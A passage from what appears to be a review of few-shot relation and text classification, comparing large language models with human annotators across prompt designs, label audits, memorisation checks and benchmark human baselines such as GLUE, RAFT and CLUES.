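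These comparisons are all between models. To find out whether people's lead over models comes from knowledge or from better inference, researchers would have to test both on a relation that neither has met, such as an invented legal bond between invented parties, giving them one example and then several. If people kept their lead, better inference would be the more likely reason, and if the lead disappeared, it probably came from knowledge.

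*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) applies meta-learning, or learning to learn, to language models that pick up new words from examples in the prompt. An invented word ensures that the label is new to the model, but the concept may still be familiar from its training data. A model that learns "fep" from three sentences about Dalmatians has probably been trained on thousands of others about them.

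## How well do large language models classify from examples in a prompt?

A large language model can take a few-shot test through in-context learning, without training on background classes. The researcher writes the support examples and the query into a prompt, and the model continues the text with an answer.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates the probability of every possible next token. Its attention layers let that calculation use everything earlier in the prompt, so a labelled sentence near the top can change the probabilities at the end. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect on later prompts. Unlike SNAIL, which had to train on episodes, a large language model learns to use examples mostly as a by-product of training to predict ordinary text.

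In an early study, *How to Unleash the Power of Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, classified relations from examples in its prompt about as well as earlier methods that tuned a smaller model along with its prompt. They got their best results by having GPT-3.5 write extra training sentences for existing methods.

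### Turning an episode into a prompt

Chakma and colleagues split each 5-way episode into five yes-or-no questions, one per relation. Each prompt contains the relation's name, a short description of it, the example sentence with its two names tagged, and the query sentence tagged the same way. It ends by asking whether the relation holds in the query, and tells the model to output only "yes" or "no".

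The model doesn't write its answer freely. Chakma and colleagues compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and count the answer as a yes if "yes" is at least as likely. Here are made-up probabilities of "yes" for two queries in the three-way episode with Newton and Leibniz:

| Query | capital_of | member_of | birth_name | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler joined the Swedish academy | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.02 | member_of |
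| Euler was born in Basel | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.10 | none of the above |

A query counts as "none of the above" (NOTA) when the model answers "no" to every question, so NOTA needs no examples of its own. This amounts to using a single threshold of 0.5 for every relation and every query, the kind of rule that did badly when Sabo and colleagues applied it to embeddings. It may work better here because the model calculates each probability from the query, the example and the description together, as BERT-PAIR did with pairs of sentences. But the procedure does not adjust the threshold to a test where about 97% of queries are NOTA.

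Before asking these questions, Chakma and colleagues use the same model to check whether the two names in the query are of the right types for each relation. For example, a relation between a person and a city can't hold between two companies. The check discards 86% of the candidate relations, which saves a lot of computation and makes the answers more precise. Without it, the F1 of Qwen3-4B on Few-Shot TACRED fell from 22.0 to 20.2. The check relies on a list of the types each relation allows, which provides more information than one example sentence would.

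Chakma and colleagues also tried a single prompt that lists all five relations, but it did much worse. Qwen3-4B's F1 was 9.3 on Few-Shot TACRED, and on a version of FewRel with 95% NOTA queries it was 22.9, compared with 32.4 for the yes-or-no questions. They report that small models misspelled relation names or invented new ones, which can't happen with the yes-or-no questions because that method only compares the probabilities of two words.

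Giving a model five relations to choose from may also lead it to pick one when none fits. When Alam and colleagues had GPT-4 classify queries into an episode's relations, it usually recognised the right relation if it was among the five, but it often chose one of them even when the query matched none. Their test was very small, so this is only weak evidence.

The comparison is flawed, though, because the five-relation prompt that Chakma and colleagues print still ends by asking for "yes" or "no", which can't answer a question about five relations. The misspelled names suggest that the models received a different instruction. If they received the printed one, the prompt caused the low scores.

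Older evidence suggests that the form of the question determines whether examples help. *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors* gave a GPT-3.5 model four examples per relation from TACRED. The examples helped little when the prompt asked for the relation directly, possibly because they drew the model towards wrong relations mentioned in the prompt. When the prompt presented the task as question answering, the model scored higher with the examples than without them. In a third format, which asked whether one sentence implied another, the score dropped substantially when the wording of the template changed.

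### More examples of the same relation

A model in a 1-shot test can still find or write more examples. Chakma and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two of Google's Gemma 3. The table gives F1 on 5-way 1-shot episodes from Few-Shot TACRED. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Examples in the prompt | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
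|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled example only | 22.0 | 35.4 | 14.5 | 33.9 |
| Plus 4 paraphrases of it | 13.5 | 31.2 | 11.3 | 30.7 |
| Plus 4 new sentences the model wrote | 25.4 | 38.7 | 14.5 | 31.9 |
| Plus 4 web sentences with similar overall meaning | 18.9 | 33.4 | 14.7 | 31.8 |
| Plus 4 web sentences with a similar link between the names | 23.6 | 35.8 | 14.5 | 30.3 |
| Plus 4 chosen from the model's own and the similar-link sentences | 26.6 | 39.4 | 14.5 | 31.8 |

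The mixture in the last row worked best for the Qwen models. Qwen3-4B reached 27.6, its highest score in the study, with nine added examples and a step that groups similar sentences to avoid repetition. The Gemma models gained almost nothing, and the larger one did best with the labelled example alone.

Paraphrasing an example sentence can leave the words that express the relation unchanged. One example, for the relation between an organisation and its top members or employees, quotes Pierre Reau, director of the company New Fabris. The paraphrases change "said" to "mentioned" or "explained", but all of them still call Reau the director of New Fabris. The sentences that the model wrote from scratch vary the words for the relation, and feature a chief executive, an executive, a director and a founder.

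Searching the web by overall meaning returned sentences on the wrong subject, such as one about laid-off workers who found jobs at another firm. Searching by the grammatical link between the names did better but still returned many poor matches. It gave a first-year university student and a scholar of the Ming dynasty as examples of an organisation's members or employees.

Adding paraphrases lowered recall in all four models. With four paraphrases added to one example, Qwen3-14B answered "yes" less often. The share of relations it found fell from 40.3% to 24.7%, while its precision rose from 31.6% to 42.5%. Varied examples tended to have the opposite effect. With nine of its own sentences in the prompt, Gemma3-12B found 64.1% of the relations, up from 51.3%, but its precision fell.

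Xu and Tenenbaum's size principle predicts this pattern, since five examples that all mention a company's director suggest a narrower class than five that mention different jobs. But paraphrases are copies of a single example, so a person who knew where they came from would ignore the repetition. The prompt doesn't tell the model where they came from, so the mistake is understandable. The models may instead be doing something simpler and just looking for whatever the examples have in common.

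(On the FewRel sentences, the paraphrase scores of the two larger models match those for newly written sentences almost digit for digit. This looks like a copying error, so the paraphrase results from Few-Shot TACRED are safer to rely on.)

For Qwen3-14B, the gain from the best mixture came entirely from fewer false alarms. In 1,000 queries, the model found 12 relations with or without the added examples, while its false alarms fell from about 26 to 18. The type check leaves about 700 yes-or-no questions per 1,000 queries, so without the added examples the model wrongly said "yes" to just under 4% of them. The test has so few relations to find that even this low error rate gives an F1 in the thirties.

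Model size affected Qwen3's F1 more than adding examples to the prompt did. Going from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised F1 by 13.4 points, while the best set of added examples raised it by 5.6 points for the smaller model and 4.0 for the larger one.

### Rewriting the prompt

The wording of the instructions matters about as much as the examples. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (June 2026), by the same three researchers, uses a program to search for better wording. In each round, a language model looks at cases where the current prompt succeeded or failed, explains why, and writes a new version. The program keeps the versions that score well on validation episodes. After the search, it edits only a few short phrases of the best prompt. The researchers' own editing method, GradPO, finds these phrases by calculating which words affect the loss most.

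Qwen3-4B scored 24.0 on Few-Shot TACRED with the starting prompt and 29.0 with the best prompt from GradPO. The GradPO paper presents 29.0 as the new record for this model, but it also reports 31.9 for a prompt that went through ten rounds of rewriting and then a rival editing method that doesn't use gradients. The highest of more than two dozen test scores is bound to be partly due to luck, whichever method produced it.

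If the 31.9 result is reliable, better wording raised Qwen3-4B's score by nearly eight points, more than any set of added examples did, and brought it within four points of Qwen3-14B with the original prompt. The search needs labelled episodes from other relations, so it still relies on background classes, but uses them to tune the prompt instead of the weights.

The improvements are also fairly specific to each model. When the researchers gave prompts refined for one model to another, the refinement helped in only three of eight cases. Some of the edits would make no sense to a person, and one left the prompt with the phrase "query inquery sentence". Wording like this more likely suits some quirk of the model it was made for than explains the task better.

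### Larger models

All of these models are small by 2026 standards. No leading commercial model seems to have a published score on Few-Shot TACRED, so the record of 39.4 applies only to models that fit on one good graphics card. The prompt-optimisation study also leaves open how larger models would perform.

The closest evidence is a comparison on ordinary relation tests. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned small models on labelled sentences from seven general collections and compared them with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The commercial models got the list of allowed relations but no examples. The table gives F1, excluding "no relation", for three of the collections and the average over all seven.

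| Model | TACRED (41 relations) | CoNLL04 (5 relations) | REBEL (268 relations) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 53.1 | 92.6 | 68.4 | 69.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no examples | 44.5 | 91.9 | 54.7 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned, 2 examples | 64.7 | 99.3 | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned, no examples | 63.0 | 98.8 | 90.6 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned, 2 examples | 69.4 | 99.5 | 92.1 | 84.4 |

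A model with half a billion weights beat both commercial models on all seven collections. The small models had trained on up to 200,000 labelled sentences from the same collections as the test, and the large ones had trained on none, so the result shows how much labels help but little about learning from a few examples. Christou and Tsoumakas themselves write that their result doesn't mean small models are "intrinsically stronger".

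The small models probably learned, in part, how each dataset's annotators tended to apply the labels. TACRED's label for a company's staff is "org:top_members/employees", and trained linguists often disagreed with how its crowd workers applied such labels. A model that has seen thousands of these decisions can imitate them, while GPT-5.4 has to guess from the label's name. The scoring was also strict, since an answer counted only if it matched the label exactly. Christou and Tsoumakas also ran GPT-5.4 on its default setting, without step-by-step reasoning, and both companies have since released stronger models.

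Still, progress has been quick. *Bridging Generative and Discriminative Learning* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 32.3 on ordinary TACRED for GPT-4 with one-shot examples in its prompt, 29.7 for GPT-3.5 and 26.5 for Llama 2. GPT-5.4, with no examples, scored 21 points more than GPT-4, although the prompts were different. GPT-4's score rises to 45.9 on the relabelled version of TACRED, which again suggests that scores on the original labels understate what these models can do.

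None of these figures can be converted into a Few-Shot TACRED score. An episode has only five relations instead of 41, which makes the choice easier, but about 97% of queries have no answer, instead of 79%, so each false alarm lowers the score more.

### Do the labels on the examples matter?

An example in a prompt could help by showing the model which texts belong to which label, as a support set is meant to. Or it could just show what the texts look like and what form the answer should take, while the model relies on what it already associates with the label's name.

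To test whether models learn from the labels in a prompt, Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced them with random ones in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). This sometimes made surprisingly little difference to accuracy. Later studies found cases where models do learn new labels from the prompt and lose accuracy when the labels are wrong.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues carried out a more thorough audit in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026). They used three collections of political texts that people had labelled according to a codebook, a list of categories with written definitions. One covers protests in the United States, another political violence in Pakistan, and the third policies in party platforms.

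They began by moving the definitions around, so that the definition of a rally might appear under the label "march". A model that followed the codebook would now call a rally a march. The table shows what Mistral-7B, an open model, did without any examples, in percent of 1,000 texts from each collection, averaged over ten rearrangements:

| | Protests | Political violence | Party platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
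| Followed the moved definition | 10.8 | 12.9 | 3.2 |
| Kept the original label | 55.8 | 20.9 | 30.3 |
| Chose another label or gave an invalid answer | 33.5 | 66.2 | 66.5 |

The model mostly ignored the definitions when they conflicted with the label names. In a smaller run that tested only one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many weights, followed the moved definitions for about a quarter of the texts on protests and violence and for none of the party platforms. Fine-tuning made models more accurate with the normal codebook, but also more likely to keep the original labels when the definitions moved.

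Examples had much more influence. For every text, Mishra and colleagues found the 8 to 20 most similar texts in the training data and put them in the prompt with their labels. Under the normal codebook, this raised Mistral's F1 from 54.8 to 77.4 on political violence and from 40.4 to 55.1 on party platforms, but made little difference on protests. Randomly chosen examples lowered the score in every comparison.

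They then moved all the definitions again. Under the new codebook, Mistral scored between 2 and 3 out of 100 when the examples kept their old labels, and between 49 and 70 when the labels matched the moved definitions. The texts and definitions were the same in both cases, so the example labels caused the difference in scores.

A much simpler program, which picks the most common label among the retrieved examples without using a language model, achieved 75% of Mistral's gain on party platforms and 93% on political violence. So with well-chosen examples, a large language model behaves much like the nearest-neighbour rule from the start of the few-shot literature, but scores a few points higher. The extra points came mostly from cases where the neighbours disagreed.

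These results are hard to reconcile with random labels making little difference, unless the effect of labels depends on which examples are chosen. When an example closely resembles the query, its label is strong evidence about the query's label, so a wrong label seriously misleads the model. If the examples are unrelated to the query, their labels provide little evidence, and the model has to rely on the category names.

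### One example, a name and a description

An episode has no pool of thousands of labelled texts to search, only one example of each relation, which may not resemble the query at all. The audit suggests that much of the model's performance here comes from the relation's name. Chakma and colleagues give the model a description as well as the name. They don't report a score for the prompt without the example, so it is unclear how much of Qwen3-14B's score of 35.4 depends on it.

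It would be surprising if nearly all of a large language model's accuracy came from the examples in its prompt. A model trained on millions of sentences about employers can identify employees without an example. The example may help to settle finer points, such as whether a member of a party counts as the party's employee.

The labellers in the 2018 FewRel test had no class names or descriptions, so a language model given both is taking a different and probably easier test. The audit suggests that names matter more than descriptions for language models, at least when the two conflict. Earlier work that Mishra and colleagues cite supports this, finding that accuracy can change a lot when researchers replace informative names with generic ones.

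A fair comparison with the FewRel labellers would leave out the descriptions and give the relations neutral names such as "relation A" and "relation B". The example would then be the only source of information about the class, which would be closer to what few-shot learning is supposed to mean.

### Facts the model already knows

A model can also get the right answer by remembering a fact about the two names, without using the sentence. To measure this, Chakma and colleagues removed the query sentence from the prompt and left only its two names. The relation's name, description and example stayed. The table gives F1 for the two smaller models:

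| Test | Qwen3-4B, names only | Qwen3-4B, whole sentence | Gemma3-4B, names only | Gemma3-4B, whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-Shot TACRED | 10.6 | 22.0 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| FewRel sentences | 25.0 | 32.4 | 3.4 | 27.6 |
| NYT29 | 50.7 | – | 30.7 | – |

Chakma and colleagues left NYT29 out of their main tests because the scores on it were high. They considered the scores on the other two datasets low enough to include them.

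Given only the two names, Qwen3-4B scored 10.6 on Few-Shot TACRED, nearly half its score with the sentence. That score doesn't require any memory of facts, because names reveal types, and a program that Alam and colleagues tested scored 10.7 using only the types of the two names. On NYT29 the type-only program scored 18.0. Qwen3-4B scored 33 points higher from the names alone, which is hard to explain unless it remembered the facts.

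The FewRel result is more worrying than Chakma and colleagues suggest. Qwen3-4B got about three quarters of its F1 from the names alone, without the sentence. Its precision was higher that way (52.0% compared with 41.7%), although it found fewer relations. Language models normally train on Wikipedia, the source of FewRel's sentences, so memory is a plausible explanation. Gemma3-4B scored only 3.4 from the names, so the problem depends on the model as well as the test. This check covered only the two smallest models in the study, and larger models generally remember more facts.

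The reverse check, which Peng and colleagues ran on BERT, hides the names instead. Its results are difficult to interpret, because hiding the names removes useful information along with any chance to remember a fact. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a study of models that judge whether claims are true, addresses this by also testing an older model whose training data ended before the events in question. That model can't remember the outcomes, so any drop in its performance when the names are hidden must come from the missing information. If a newer model's performance drops more than that, the extra drop measures its reliance on memory.

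The newer model's overall accuracy hardly showed the problem, but the model recognised true claims about events in 2020 only when the names were visible. With the names hidden, it rejected some claims that it had previously accepted with full confidence. The same control would work for relation tests if the sentences were newer than the older model's training data. TACRED and FewRel are too old for this with any of the models discussed here, so the test would need a new set of sentences.

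## How do models and people compare on other text classification tasks?

The only human baseline for relation classification is the roughly 175 answers that people gave on FewRel in 2018. Researchers have tested people on a much wider range of other texts, including film reviews, bank queries, legal clauses and political speeches. People score 30 points higher than the models on some of these tests and 20 points lower on others. The tasks differ in difficulty, but a good deal of the spread comes from differences in the conditions under which people took them.

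### Twenty examples for people, thousands for BERT

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE, a set of nine tests of sentence understanding. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence implies another, and whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. Nangia and Bowman gave crowd workers short instructions and had each practise on 20 examples with answers. Five workers then labelled each test item, and the majority label counted as the human answer.

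People averaged 87.1 and BERT 80.5. The best system at the time, a BERT variant called BigBird, averaged 83.9. But these models had trained on the full GLUE data, which has hundreds of thousands of examples for some tasks. Nangia and Bowman therefore retrained BERT on less:

| | Average of nine tasks | Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | Same question? (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 practice examples | 87.1 | 92.0 | 80.4 |
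| BERT, all training data | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.3 |
| BERT, 5,000 examples | 75.8 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
| BERT, 1,000 examples | 70.7 | 66.5 | 77.8 |
| BERT, 500 examples | 68.5 | 61.8 | 75.4 |

People's average lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 18.6 as BERT got less training data. BERT beat people on three of the nine tasks when trained on all the data, but on none when trained on 1,000 examples. Even 500 examples is 25 times the 20 that the workers practised on, so this was a few-shot test only for the people.

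BERT's extra training data helped it on the Quora task. Nangia and Bowman couldn't write short instructions that matched the Quora labels, and they had no access to the material the dataset's creators had used. Workers had to guess from 20 examples where the creators drew the line between similar questions and identical ones, while BERT could learn it from 364,000 examples.

People initially did better than models on GLUE. By 2021 many models had matched or passed them on GLUE and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, but those models had large training sets.

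### Fifty examples for both

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to giving models and people the same information. It contains 11 classification tasks with practical uses, such as finding reports of drug side effects or sorting customers' questions to a bank. Each task has 50 randomly drawn labelled examples in total, roughly the number that users of a classification tool seemed willing to label by hand.

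Crowd workers got a sheet with all 50 examples, the names of the classes and the task instructions. They labelled 100 texts per job, and the most common of five answers counted. The main competitor was GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, which got its examples in the prompt. The scores are F1, calculated for each class and then averaged:

| Task | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 73.5 | 62.7 |
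| Bank queries (77 classes) | 60.7 | 29.9 |
| Reading level of a news article | 64.6 | 43.1 |
| Drug side effects | 83.0 | 68.6 |
| Unfair terms of service | 62.7 | 57.4 |
| Rulings that overturn a precedent | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| Research on AI safety | 60.9 | 65.6 |
| Papers to include in a review on charity | 46.8 | 51.6 |

People scored higher than GPT-3 on eight of the 11 tasks. Their biggest lead was on the bank queries, which have 77 classes. The 50 labelled examples could not cover them all, so both people and GPT-3 had to rely on the class names for at least 27. GPT-3 scored higher on the other three tasks, two of which require specialist knowledge of law or AI safety.

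GPT-3 and the workers were not compared on equal terms, because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. For each task, Alex and colleagues put between 5 and 50 examples in the prompt, choosing the ones most similar to the text being classified and shortening them where they didn't fit. Only one or two complete news articles would have fitted in the prompt, while the workers could read all 50.

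The last row of the table shows why scores from small human samples can be unreliable. A program that excludes every paper from the charity review scores 49.3, which implies that about 97% of the papers don't belong in it. A sample of 100 papers would contain about three that belong. Missing all three and wrongly including nine others would give exactly 46.8, the human score. If that is what happened, the human score depends mostly on three papers.

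People had the highest score on RAFT for about eight months. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) presents T-Few, a method that adapts a pretrained model by training a small number of weights on the labelled examples. T-Few scored 75.8 on RAFT, 2.3 points above people and 13.1 above GPT-3. The next-best system scored about six points below T-Few, which also put it below people.

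A lead of 2.3 points is small. The human average comes from 1,100 texts, which would give a margin of error of about 2.6 points if the scores were plain accuracy, and F1 varies more than that on tasks with imbalanced classes, such as the charity review. The people also weren't specialists, and Alex and colleagues expected experts to do better. They noted that in practice someone with legal training would label the court rulings.

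### Ten, twenty or thirty examples

In *CLUES*, Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave people and models the same 10, 20 or 30 labelled examples of each task. A different three crowd workers took each version. They labelled the examples one by one, saw the right answer after each, and then took the test. Another three workers took the test with only a short description of the task. The human score is the average of the three workers' individual scores, not the score of their combined vote.

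Two of the six tasks are sentence classification. One is to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the other, MNLI, is to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives accuracy for people, for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt, and for RoBERTa fine-tuned to do the task by filling in a missing word, as in pretraining.

| | No examples | 10 | 20 | 30 |
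|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, people | 83.5 | 79.8 | 83.0 | 83.7 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | – | 88.8 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Sentiment, GPT-3 | – | 85.9 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| MNLI, people | 64.4 | 78.1 | 78.6 | 69.4 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | – | 57.7 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| MNLI, GPT-3 | – | 33.5 | 33.1 | 33.2 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that there is a "huge gap" between models and people when examples are few, with GPT-3 on sentiment as the only exception. But in their results, RoBERTa also beat people on sentiment at every number of examples. The gap did appear on MNLI, where GPT-3 did no better than guessing among three answers and RoBERTa was far behind people.

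Examples didn't help people classify sentiment, because they already know what a positive film review looks like, so the task description was enough. On MNLI, ten examples raised people's accuracy by almost 14 points, probably because the meaning of "neutral" in this test isn't obvious from a description.

Oddly, people's MNLI score fell 9 points between 20 and 30 examples. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that extra examples might sometimes hurt, but also that the last three workers may have been weaker. Three people are too few to tell. RoBERTa gained 3 points over the same range, so people's lead shrank from 20 points to 8.

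### Instructions instead of examples

More recent comparisons mostly drop the support set and instead give people and large language models the same written instructions to see who applies them better. This is reasonable to measure, because many researchers now use these models this way, but it doesn't test learning from a few examples.

El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, compared people with language models and with embedding models. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, replicated text-coding tasks from political science. Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, used anthropologists' descriptions of rituals, and Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, introduced a benchmark called ContentBench. None of the four is a few-shot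 test, and only two have a human score for the whole test:

| Study | Texts | Source of the "correct" label | Human score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Assadi and colleagues | 7 sets of 40 to 48 short texts | The original datasets | Yes |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 100 texts from each of 14 studies | None, only agreement between coders | Yes |
| Goodall and colleagues | 567 excerpts, 115 features each | Almost always one expert | Only for six other features |
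| Haman | 1,000 synthetic posts | Three AI models that agreed | No |

On El Assadi and colleagues' classification tasks, people averaged 79.1% accuracy, GPT-5 78.9% and the best embedding model 80.3%. People and GPT-5 worked from the same instructions, and the people couldn't see any correct answers. An embedding model can't follow instructions in this way because an embedding doesn't name a class, so the usual solution is to fit a simple classifier to the embeddings of some labelled texts. The embedding models therefore had information that people and GPT-5 lacked.

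The average hides large differences between the seven sets. The table includes the 95% margin around each human score:

| Texts | People | Margin | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in social media posts | 45.8 | 32.6–59.7 | 37.5 |
| Sentiment, Arabic | 95.0 | 83.5–98.6 | 92.5 |
| Sentiment, English | 77.5 | 62.5–87.7 | 100.0 |
| Sentiment, Norwegian | 85.0 | 70.9–92.9 | 92.5 |
| Sentiment, Russian | 92.5 | 80.1–97.4 | 87.5 |
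| Toxic comments | 73.3 | 59.0–84.0 | 73.3 |
| Sentiment in tweets | 84.4 | 71.2–92.3 | 68.9 |

GPT-5 scores within the human margin on five sets, above it on English sentiment and below it on tweets. People would lead by four points on average without the English sentiment set, and GPT-5 would lead by about two without the tweets. Both sets have 45 texts or fewer. All nine language models in the study scored at least 93% on English sentiment, so the human score of 77.5% probably has more to do with the two people who took that test than with how hard the texts are.

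**Agreement between coders.** Nakamura and colleagues avoided the problem of correct labels by measuring how far coders agreed with each other. The three researchers, all doctoral students in political science, coded every text themselves and had 13 language models code the same texts with identical codebooks. A typical task was to decide whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of coders.

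On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the students. On the other seven tasks, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. So these models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another.

The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as people. Nakamura and colleagues set one student aside and checked whether the other two agreed about a text. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. For each of two studies, experts with doctorates in the subject coded the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first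 group and 60% on the second.

This is good evidence that recent models can stand in for careful non-specialists. It is weaker evidence that the models match a trained team, because the students had no practice round and didn't discuss hard cases, as coding teams normally would. The codebooks may also have suited the models, since GPT-5.5 helped to draft them and their layout follows advice on prompting language models. However, Nakamura and colleagues got the same main result when they repeated the analysis on three studies with their original codebooks. A tie also means little when the coders barely agree. In a task about emotive language in parliament, the students agreed on 53% of texts, about the same as if they had tossed coins.

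**Rituals.** Goodall and colleagues found much worse results on descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Seven language models recorded 115 features of each ritual, such as its purpose, how long it lasted and whether people danced. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, reached an F1 of 0.41. Models did fairly well on features the text states outright, such as a funeral or a dance, and badly on those a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. Longer excerpts also lowered their scores.

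These 115 features have no human score because one expert supplied nearly all the labels. Two coders independently labelled six other features, all about people moving or singing together. Their average kappa was 0.57, and the best model, GPT-5 Nano, had an F1 of 0.54. Kappa and F1 aren't comparable, but the published error rates allow a rough estimate of the human F1. Human coders missed a feature in 51% of the cases where it was present and reported it in 4% of the cases where it was absent, and the two coders agreed on 89% of all judgments. If those rates describe one coder scored against the other, features were present in about 15% of judgments, and the human F1 is about 0.57.

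On those six features, the best model may have performed about as well as a second human coder, though both did poorly. Goodall and colleagues argue that models fell short of people even where people agreed. On synchronised singing, for example, the coders' kappa was 0.92 and the best model's F1 was 0.75. But on dancing, the coders' kappa and the best model's F1 were both 0.79. None of the seven models is among the strongest available now.

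On ContentBench, the best low-cost models agree with labels from other models on 97% to 99% of posts. The task is to sort posts about academic research into praise, critique, sarcasm, questions and procedural remarks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, then labelled them along with Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept only posts on which all three models agreed and checked the labels himself.

A score of 99% therefore means that a cheap model almost always gives the same answer as three expensive ones on posts where the expensive ones showed no uncertainty. This helps someone choose a model to code 50,000 posts for a few dollars. It can't show that models have caught up with people, because nobody measured how often people agree with these labels, and Haman's procedure probably removed the posts people would be most likely to disagree about.

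### What a fair human baseline needs

A human score depends partly on which people the researchers choose. On GLUE's test of whether a sentence is grammatical, Nangia and Bowman's crowd workers scored 66.4, about the same as BigBird's 65.4, but linguistics doctoral students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the doctoral students consistently less than the language models did. Those models outperform the crowd workers and tie with the students.

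Screening has a similar effect. In *SuperGLUE* (2019), only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round could go on to the real test, so its human scores describe the better half of the workers. However, Tedeschi and colleagues point out that four of its ten human scores come from the papers that introduced those tasks. El Assadi and colleagues did the labelling themselves. They were all men between 20 and 35 who work with language technology, which is a narrow sample for judging emotion or toxicity.

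People also need enough practice to know what the labels mean. The annotators for the human baseline in *FewCLUE* (2021), a Chinese few-shot benchmark, labelled 30 to 50 practice texts, compared their answers with the correct ones and discussed them with each other until they felt confident. They scored 82.40%. A model given a similar number of examples has no equivalent of this discussion.

Better instructions can matter more than practice. One of the political science tasks was to judge whether officials discuss an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote its vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the three students rose from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the students, but two small models did worse with the longer instructions. A human baseline measured with the old codebook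 would have made the task look almost impossible for people.

Rewriting the instructions can also change which answers are right. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) studied sentences from the language-learning company Duolingo that reveal something about the speaker, such as that she is a woman or eats meat. After they revised the guidelines, a sentence like "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as a sign of a vegetarian speaker. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed with a kappa above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Agreement on the whole collection would be higher, because they deliberately picked many sentences on which a model disagreed with the old labels. When they left the detailed guidelines out of the prompt, GPT-4.1's F1 for "meat-eater" fell from 85.7 to 51.7. People tested without those guidelines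 would presumably lose points too.

The emotion posts show how hard it is to give models and people the same information, as a fair test requires. The best embedding model scored 75.4% on them, 30 points above people. But all nine language models, given the same instructions as people, scored below people, between 29% and 43%. Labelled examples alone don't explain the embedding model's lead, because the median embedding model scored only 44%. Only two of the 13 embedding models scored above 57%, and those two are closely related. Perhaps their training data included these posts or others labelled in the same way. If so, their advantage came from having learned the annotators' habits.

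Whether a model outperforms people can depend on how many people judge each item. On film reviews, Nangia and Bowman's workers scored 97.8% after 20 practice examples, while Mukherjee and colleagues' workers scored 83.0% after the same number. GPT-3 scored 92.0% in the second study, nine points above the workers there and about six below those in the first. Both studies measured plain accuracy, but on different test samples.

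Voting could account for most of the difference. If their mistakes were independent, five people who are each right 83% of the time would reach 96% by majority vote. On MNLI, where individuals scored 78.6%, the same calculation gives about 93%, close to the 92.0% that Nangia and Bowman's panel scored. Voting should help less than this in practice, and Nangia and Bowman may also have found better workers, since they paid about $17 an hour on average, compared with $12.

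Combining several answers also helps models, but less than it helps people. Goodall and colleagues ran several models ten times on each ritual and took the most common answer, which typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.02. The gain is small because one model is likely to repeat the same mistakes across runs, whereas different people make different mistakes. Whether to compare a model with one person or with a panel depends on what the model would replace. For example, a company that pays one person to read each complaint should compare the model with one person.

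A vote between two labellers is tied whenever they disagree, as they did on 17 of the 45 tweets in El Assadi and colleagues' set. At least one of them was wrong each time, so their average accuracy was at most 81.1%. The published human score is 84.4%, more than three points higher, so either El Assadi and colleagues didn't average the two labellers' scores or one of the figures is wrong.

The hardest choice is how to decide the correct label when people disagree. In one emotion post, the writer feels "very cheated" about supporting a family while someone else plays games all day, but the label counted as correct is "joy". The two labellers agreed with each other on only 52% of the emotion posts, so a model that scores higher than they did may have learned to reproduce odd labels.

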